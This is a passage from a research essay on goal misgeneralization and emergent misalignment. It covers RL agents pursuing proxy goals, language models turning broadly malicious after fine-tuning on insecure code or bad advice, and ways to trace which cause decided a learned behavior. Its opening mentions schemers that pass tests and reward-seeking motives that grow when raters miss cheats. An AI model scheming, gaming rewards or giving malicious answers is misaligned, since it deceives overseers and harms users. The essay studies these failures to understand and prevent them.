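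The comparison with overfitting is also weak because an overfitted model does badly on an ordinary test, so developers notice and correct it, while a schemer would pass the test by definition. The 100 copies of BERT are a closer parallel. They all generalized well to new MNLI examples, but most relied heavily on word overlap, so good generalization on familiar data did not determine which rule they had learned. But counting would not have predicted their behavior either, because it doesn't explain why all of them failed on passive sentences and only some on swapped subjects.

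*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from 2025, uses selection instead of counting to explain which motives a system acquires. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside the system lead to rewarded behavior. A desire for reward, a scheme to gain power and a mix of narrower habits could all produce highly rewarded behavior, so selection alone does not decide between them. The result then depends on the prior, meaning how likely the system was to acquire each motive before rewards came into play. Simplicity and the habits learned in pretraining would both affect this prior.

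Unlike a count, this account also covers ties that are slightly imperfect. Suppose 99% of a system's behavior comes from honest motives and 1% from a wish for reward, and each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by the reward it earns. If both always earn 1, the shares stay at 99% and 1%. But if raters miss a cheat that earns more than honest behavior in one case out of a hundred, the honest motives earn 0.99 on average and the wish for reward earns 1. After 1,000 rounds, the ratio between them has shifted by a factor of about 23,000, and the wish for reward accounts for 99.6% of the behavior. Real training is much less tidy, but the example shows how a small, steady error by raters can outweigh a strong prior.

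A follow-up by the same author, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this model leaves out reflection and deliberation, through which a capable system might change its own motives in ways that no reward had selected.

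## Which goal does a model pursue when training rewarded several?

No one can reliably list the motives of a large AI system. But in a video game, researchers can make two goals earn the same reward during training, then test the agent in situations where the goals call for different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the first such experiments with deep reinforcement learning, including the one with the moved coin, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" only when the agent stays competent in the new situation. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has lost its skill, which is a different failure.

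### Four games

The agents learned from screen images in games adapted from Procgen, a collection whose games generate new levels automatically. They typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so they could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

| Game | Rewarded in training | Proxy goal | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right end of the level | Moving right | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
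| Maze with cheese | Reaching cheese, always in the upper right corner | Going to that corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Reaching anything yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

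In CoinRun and the cheese maze, training rewarded reaching an object and reaching a place equally, and the agents pursued the place. In the line maze, the object's position varied from the start, so training instead rewarded pursuing its color and pursuing its shape equally. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, color was the proxy. The 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

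In keys and chests, collecting keys and opening chests were not exactly tied, because keys earned nothing by themselves. But in a training level with, say, five keys and ten chests, every key will open a chest, so an agent that collects all the keys is doing the right thing. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward. The trained agent fetched them anyway, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward, which makes them easier to learn from. More generally, they expect a model to pursue a proxy when its inductive bias favors the proxy, for example because the proxy relies on simpler features.

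Two parts of one agent can also learn different goals from the same training. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both used the same image-processing layers.

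### How little it takes to break the tie

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test. This improvement came from a tiny difference in reward. If an agent that always runs to the end hit half of the randomly placed coins by accident, it would miss the coin in 1% of the training levels and earn an average of 9.9 points instead of 10.

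*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were hitting it only by chance. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where they had never seen one.

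Agents were harder to correct in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area around the corner where the cheese could be placed. Agents got better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large. The layout of the two games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent starts at the left, so every coin is to its right, and it can keep moving right as long as it also learns to touch the coin. In a maze, the path to the corner can lead away from the cheese.

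A small difference in reward therefore does not always determine which goal an agent learns. In the image experiments on simplicity bias, networks relied on a simple feature even when doing so reduced their accuracy by 5%. Minimax regret, the training objective studied in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, is one attempt to give more weight to the rare situations that distinguish one goal from another.

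### A thousand agents and a yellow line

The line maze seems to show that agents favor color over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigates why by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

They first found a flaw in the original experiment. The program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Suppose the two vanish independently, and an agent with no preference heads for the only object it can see, or picks at random if it sees both or neither. That agent would reach the gem in about 65% of trials. The flaw therefore makes the original 89% much less impressive, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

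Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, with a fixed size of five squares by five, in which both objects stayed visible. It also cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new levels. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing one object 80% of the time as a full preference.

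Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores color. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. Suppose it has learned to use the green grid. A yellow gem is bright in that grid and a red line is not, so the agent goes to the gem and seems to choose by color. But a green line is as bright in that grid as the gem, so the agent can tell them apart by shape. An agent that uses the red grid does the reverse. A green line is dim in that grid, so the agent goes to the gem.

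To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line.

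Both a shared bias and chance affected the agents' preferences. On the original textured backgrounds, agents from nearly all seeds had the same preference when the alternative was a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect this was due to the textures, whose colors are spread unevenly over the three grids. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The agents could still use either of two equally good grids, and which one they used varied with the seed. A researcher who had tested only the red line would have seen 100 agents with much the same preference and missed that they recognized the line in different ways.

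The color grids do not explain every preference. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently also learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only the red grid carries information. They expected these agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, but the agents split about evenly, and the researchers do not know why.

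Some outcomes are also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, there is an 82% chance that 100 runs will produce none.

### A wrong rule from ten examples

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also covers systems trained without rewards. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, gets it to do the task well. Its behavior is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the task its designers intended, but its behavior is consistent with another goal instead of the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent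 a goal or want to reach it.

One of their examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample conversations about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. In each, the computer asked for the values of the two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, however, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user told it the value of 6. The samples fit two rules, "ask about each unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also told the model to give the value once all variables were known, which should have favored the first rule, but the model followed the second.

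Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens. But the researchers also came across one failure they hadn't planned. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe its penalties. It scored lower than an agent moving at random.

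### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can create a similar tie in a language model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow fault is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misconduct largely disappeared when the training requests asked for the same code for use in a security course.

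Unlike the reward in CoinRun, the training examples here were bad in themselves, but they fit two rules equally well. A model that writes insecure code when asked for code and a model that is malicious in general would both give the answers in the training data.

Models favor the broad rule across many kinds of training data. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Advice with subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 168 prompts outside those subjects. This agreement suggests a shared bias rather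 than chance in a particular run.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. They suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already contains a representation of it. Under reinforcement learning, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, but after supervised fine-tuning the two were about equally misaligned. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the starting policy matters more.

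### Why the broad rule wins

Turner and colleagues (2025) built cleaner examples of emergent misalignment, using bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared the general and narrow solutions on efficiency (fitting the training data well with a small change to the model) and stability (keeping that fit when the weights are disturbed). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by these measures, the general solution was much easier to reach.

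A model with two weights shows how the broad solution can be more efficient. Suppose each unit of the weight g adds 3 units of bad advice on every question, because the model already has a well-developed representation of a reckless character. Each unit of the weight m adds only 1 unit, and only on medical questions. The amount of bad advice is then 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others. The training data are all medical, and fitting them requires an amount of 2.

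| Solution | g | m | Sum of squares | Bad advice on medical questions | Bad advice on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Broad | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.8 |

All three solutions fit the data perfectly, but the narrow one needs a much larger change to the weights. As in the earlier example with the input (1, 3), gradient descent moves one weight three times as fast as the other. Here the faster weight is g, so 90% of the trained fault carries over to questions that weren't in the training data.

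Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changes during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules, according to the conference version of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found no run that fit the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere. Across their other models and datasets, a closer fit to the training data usually went with more misconduct. These results support the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but they tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also note that all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

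Nadaf looked for the ready-made character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a text describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a text describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay in largely the same few directions, overlapping 657 times as much as random directions would.

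Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking the directions also removed the narrow fault that the data were supposed to teach, which was giving bad advice on one subject. This suggests that the narrow and broad faults depended on the same structure.

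There are two possible explanations. Bad answers in training may serve as evidence about what kind of speaker the model is imitating, which then affects its behavior on every subject. Or the changes that serve the narrow task may spill over into other behavior. One of Nadaf's results supports the first explanation. A fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misconduct when it was spread over four subjects, as one would expect if spreading it made it stronger evidence about the speaker. Another of Nadaf's results fits this explanation less well. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models fine-tuned on code requested for teaching did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, whereas in Betley and colleagues' experiment the teaching purpose had largely prevented the effect.

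The character probably comes from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that controlled misconduct in four models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. If so, the starting model would partly determine which of the rewarded goals the trained model pursues, as it can in ordinary RLHF.

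### When training rules out the broad rule

In the two-weight model, adding good advice on other subjects requires 3g to be zero, so only the narrow solution still fits. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried something similar with real models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

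So the model had learned something like "behave badly when the subject is the sea" rather than the narrowest rule, "poison fish recipes". The harmless recipes ruled out general malice, but many intermediate rules fit the data equally well.

As with the coins, a small proportion of harmless data, this time from a different field, changed which rule the model learned. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. Unlike the change with the coins, this one could mislead developers, because a standard test would show almost nothing wrong.

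Other work tries to predict how far a trained behavior will spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) proposes that a model has a default character that influences its behavior everywhere, and more local characters tied to particular contexts. Training that changes the default character spreads widely, while training that changes a local one stays closer to its context. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model shows a trait in the subject it was trained on often predicts the rate in new subjects, across models and training settings.

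Superficial features of the data can distort such experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to stop the misconduct, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the misconduct returned in the second round, so the apparent effect of the good advice had depended on length. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment, and results of that kind need the same check.

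### Does "goal" claim too much?

Saying that an agent wants to reach the corner may attribute more to it than the evidence supports. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that whether a system has a goal can't be measured objectively. One common definition counts a system as goal-directed if assuming it pursues some goal predicts its behavior well. But in a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering fits that goal as well as any other behavior. And a mouse that runs to the cheese could want this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a chosen model fits the system.

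Experiments can answer some of these questions. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" described the CoinRun agent equally well until the researchers made the wall passable. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, so a statement about an agent's goal is best read as a prediction about a certain range of situations. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only such a prediction.

Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares how probable a path would be if it came from an agent pursuing one of many possible goals or from a device with a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. On a simple grid, a path to the goal's old position was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation, while a path that imitated lost skill was more probable under the device explanation. However, the researchers generated these paths from simple rules, and they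 acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The yellow line illustrates the objection. Much of the agent's apparent preference for color over shape came from which color grid it used to recognize its target, rather than from what it was after. The word also fits emergent misalignment poorly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers to harmless questions but treats harmful requests much as before does not seem to be pursuing a single malicious aim.

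*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one language model agent coped well with changes that didn't make its task harder, but that irrelevant objects resembling a goal could distract it.

The best evidence for speaking of goals comes from inside the cheese maze agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco's networks, which had trained with cheese in the five-by-five area at the upper right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it pursued neither goal consistently. Three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

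About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activity marked where the cheese was. When they replaced that activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a spot the researchers had picked, though it sometimes ignored that spot, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

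## How can one find out which cause decided a particular case?

Mini and colleagues could tell what changed the maze agent's next move because they had altered one signal in its network and left the rest alone. Researchers can study training the same way by retraining a system with one factor changed and the others held fixed, then checking whether it learns the same behavior.

### Changing one thing at a time

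Suppose people like jokes A and B equally, but a trained assistant almost always tells joke A. The table shows what four new training runs could reveal.

| What changes | If joke B now wins | If joke A still wins |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's seed | Chance in sampling or data order decided | Something the runs share probably decided |
| The reward model | The scores for the two jokes decided | The scores did not decide, or both reward models lean the same way |
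| The starting policy | Habits from earlier training decided | The rewards or the training method favor A from either start |
| The samples the learner sees | What the learner happened to try decided | A wins even when the learner tries both |

Getting the same joke from a few training runs with different seeds is only weak evidence that something other than chance decided the outcome. If the two jokes were equally likely to win each run, three runs would all end with the same joke 25% of the time, and ten runs would do so 0.2% of the time.

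To test the reward model's effect, designers could keep the model and set the two jokes' scores equal by hand. Replacing the reward model would be a less precise test because it can change more than the scores. A new seed alone can reverse how it ranks tied answers, and the replacement may also start from a different language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that kept the value biases of the language models they were built on, even when the researchers controlled the source and quantity of the preference data. To test the starting policy's effect, designers could briefly fine-tune the original policy until it tells both jokes equally often. Another company's model would be a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways. To test the effect of early samples, designers could put equal numbers of both jokes in the first batches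 and then let the learner sample freely.

Changing one possible cause at a time can still mislead when two causes interact. For example, a reward model that prefers joke B has no effect if the starting policy never produces joke B, but it could reverse the outcome if the starting policy produces both jokes. Researchers can detect this interaction by testing all four combinations of two starting policies and two reward models.

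Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used such a design to study cognitive biases. One example is preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. They then grouped the models in different ways and measured how well the bias scores separated the groups, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (clear separation). Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Changing the seed altered some bias scores considerably, but averaging over seeds left a recognizable pattern.

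The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, although 0.104 is a low score. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that their pretraining text was responsible. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which might have preserved more of the original models than full fine-tuning would. But they saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

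### Splitting up a log ratio

If training used a KL penalty, the ratio formula allows a rough diagnosis without new runs. It predicts that the trained policy's log ratio will equal the reference policy's log ratio plus the reward gap divided by beta. Any difference between the predicted and actual values must come from something other than the reference policy and the reward.

The following example uses invented numbers, and the method it illustrates is not an established test. Output A is three times as likely as output B before training and 20 times as likely afterward. The reward model scores A 0.04 higher than B, and beta is 0.05.

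| Source | Calculation | Share of the log ratio | Multiplies A's lead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | ln 3 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Reward model | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Optimizer and sampling | Remainder | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Total | ln 20 | 3.00 | 20 |

The best policy would produce A only 6.7 times as often as B, so the rewards and the penalty cannot explain all of A's lead. Asking people which they prefer would do little to check the reward model's contribution, because detecting so slight a preference would take nearly 10,000 votes.

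More runs with new seeds could help explain the remainder. If ten runs all leave a remainder of about 1.1, the optimizer is probably biased toward A. If the remainders vary widely around zero, chance in sampling is the more likely cause.

The breakdown does not show what would have happened under other conditions. Plain gradient steps widen an existing lead, so the last 1.10 might disappear if A and B started out equally likely. The reference policy would then account for much more than the 1.10 in its row. Finding out would require a new run in which A and B start out equally likely.

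The calculation also relies on several assumptions:

- The reward used in training must be the reward model's score. Under GRPO, which rescales rewards, a standard deviation of 0.5 would make the gap effectively 0.08, double the reward model's share to 1.60 and leave a remainder of only 0.30.
- Training must have run long enough. If it had stopped when A was four times as likely as B, the remainder would be −0.51, probably because the policy was still on its way to 6.7.
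- A and B must be single outputs. If each is a type of answer with many wordings, equal average scores can hide a difference. Suppose half of A's wordings score 1.0 and half score 1.2, while all of B's score 1.1. With beta at 0.05, the best policy multiplies A's lead by 3.8, because it strongly favors A's best wordings.
- The ratios must be accurate. If the 20-to-1 ratio comes from 100 A's and five B's, the log ratio has a standard error of 0.46, and so does the remainder.

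Without a KL penalty, the formula does not apply. Training may still end near the starting policy, as *RL's Razor* argues, but one cannot calculate the reward model's share without a beta.

### Following a model through its training

Developers usually train an assistant in stages, and changes in the log ratio of A's probability to B's add up across stages, with or without a KL penalty. Suppose A and B are equally likely after pretraining. If A is 3 times as likely as B after supervised fine-tuning, 6 times as likely after training on comparisons and 20 times as likely after reinforcement learning, the three stages add 1.10, 0.69 and 1.20 to the natural log ratio. This calculation requires a saved copy of the model from each stage.

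The developers of Olmo 3, a family of language models, released such copies. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

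| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came from imitating supplied answers, before it had learned from any comparisons or rewards. Those answers came from only two other language models, whereas Instruct learned from a wider mix. Training on comparisons removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left. Someone who studied only the finished models might have blamed the feedback for losses that mostly happened earlier.

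These results do not isolate the effect of the data, however, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the copy of Think that had already lost 62% of its diversity. The −38 in the table therefore reflects a partial recovery. Instruct and Think also trained on different comparisons. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much less accurate, solving 50–61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

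A model's answers also become less diverse when it stops giving wrong ones, which has nothing to do with ties. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. About 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. They also made Think answer without first writing out its reasoning. This lowered its accuracy on many tasks but did not restore the lost diversity, so the reasoning format was not what kept its answers alike.

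Diversity measures show when alternatives disappear but not why a particular one wins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing tendency of the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, these mentions were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it.

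The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have fully explained why the model mentioned the creatures. OpenAI therefore compared outputs for the same task with and without mentions of the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to samples with those instructions.

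The habit then got into the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than its predecessor. The habit may therefore have begun with a reward and reached a later model through imitation. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so a decline in later models would not show how much the reward and the data had each contributed.

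### Adding and removing a suspected cause

Researchers who suspect that a particular change inside a trained model caused a behavior can test this directly. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) did so in *ECHO* for a failure in which models trained to rank answers begin repeating a single token.

Many ranking losses depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. If the answers have average log probabilities of −1 and −2 per token, lowering both by 30 leaves the difference at 1 and the loss unchanged, although the model is now far less likely to write either answer. An overseer would object to the resulting nonsense, so the two versions of the model tie in the training loss but not in human judgment.

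Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving responses, ranked by how serious their consequences would be. The model learned to identify the best response in 99.5% of new lists, but nearly everything it wrote turned into repetitions of the token "textt". Four tests showed that an offset caused the repetition. This offset was a shift in the network's final internal state that was almost the same for every prompt and for both good and bad responses. In four models that failed this way, the offset lowered the log probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7 on average.

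| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply only the offset to the original model's internal states | The repeated token became the likeliest at nearly every position |
| Hide the offset from the loss during training | An offset still grew, but no token took over |
| Add the offset to the original model as it writes | The token dominated every test answer; random shifts of the same size did not cause this |
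| Subtract half of the offset's effect from the failed model | The share of degenerate answers fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts |

Which token the model repeated depended on the original model and the training data as well as the offset. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the offset that favored "textt", the model repeated a different token. Llama 2 repeated "Conf" after training on other data, and OLMo 2 repeated "contador" after training on the driving lists.

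They also varied the loss. Adding a reference policy to their ranking loss still left 99% of samples degenerate. Standard direct preference optimization avoided the problem because it stops pushing the two answers apart much sooner, at a difference of about 0.3 per token instead of 42. The repetition appeared in 14 of 17 base models. But most settings had only one seed, so it is unclear how much chance affected the individual results.

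### When separate models agree

People who have access only to finished models can still compare them. If ten answers are equally good and each model picks one at random, two models will give the same answer 10% of the time. Agreement well above 10% suggests a common cause, such as similar training data or raters with similar tastes.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Pairs from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they list pretraining data, alignment training and the use of other models' outputs among the possible causes.

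Similarity scores overstate this agreement, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs scored that high under one sampling method, so some of the agreement is real. Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river, as did 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 other models.

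Chance in separate training runs cannot plausibly explain such a strong shared preference. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit or exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that no one has measured how often people would choose the river. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

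Quality differences matter less when the options are equivalent by design. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random in 200 such situations and sampled each choice 50 times. Most models tended to choose C from four blank options labeled A to D, and to choose arrows pointing right or up. When Greek letters replaced the usual labels in one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose gamma 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 72%, while GPT 5.1 mostly chose beta.

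Models agreed less on other choices. In English, GPT 5.1 called heads in 84% of simulated coin tosses and Grok 4 Fast in 34%. Chance during training might explain this difference, but so might the two companies' different data, raters and methods. Only a comparison of copies of one model trained with different seeds could show that chance was the cause. When Zheng and colleagues changed only the language of the request, from English to Chinese, GPT 5.1 called heads 54% of the time. The change of language therefore caused the drop, which suggests that the model's preference depends partly on what it learned from text in each language.

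Shared mistakes provide similar evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of models, agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and lists shared data, human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons.

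The test itself can also create a pattern. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that one model's errors on different questions seemed related only when the questions shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. Models can also agree for different reasons, as did the maze agents that chose the same yellow gem but recognized it by different color grids.

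Comparing earlier versions of models that favor the same answer could show whether shared text or shared raters caused the agreement, which the finished models alone cannot show. If the pretrained models already favor that answer, shared text is the more likely cause. If they begin to agree only during later training, the cause is more likely to be similar raters, similar reward models or examples written by the same language models.

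## What can designers do to settle the choice themselves?

A designer who cares how a robot moves can add a style term to its reward, and one who wants an agent to fetch coins can vary where the coins are placed. Averaging several reward models shrinks accidental differences in score between tied answers, and stress tests show when equally accurate models behave differently. Most of these measures work only if designers already suspect a particular tie. For example, they have to realize that the coin's position might matter before they would think to vary it.

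### Training where the goals differ

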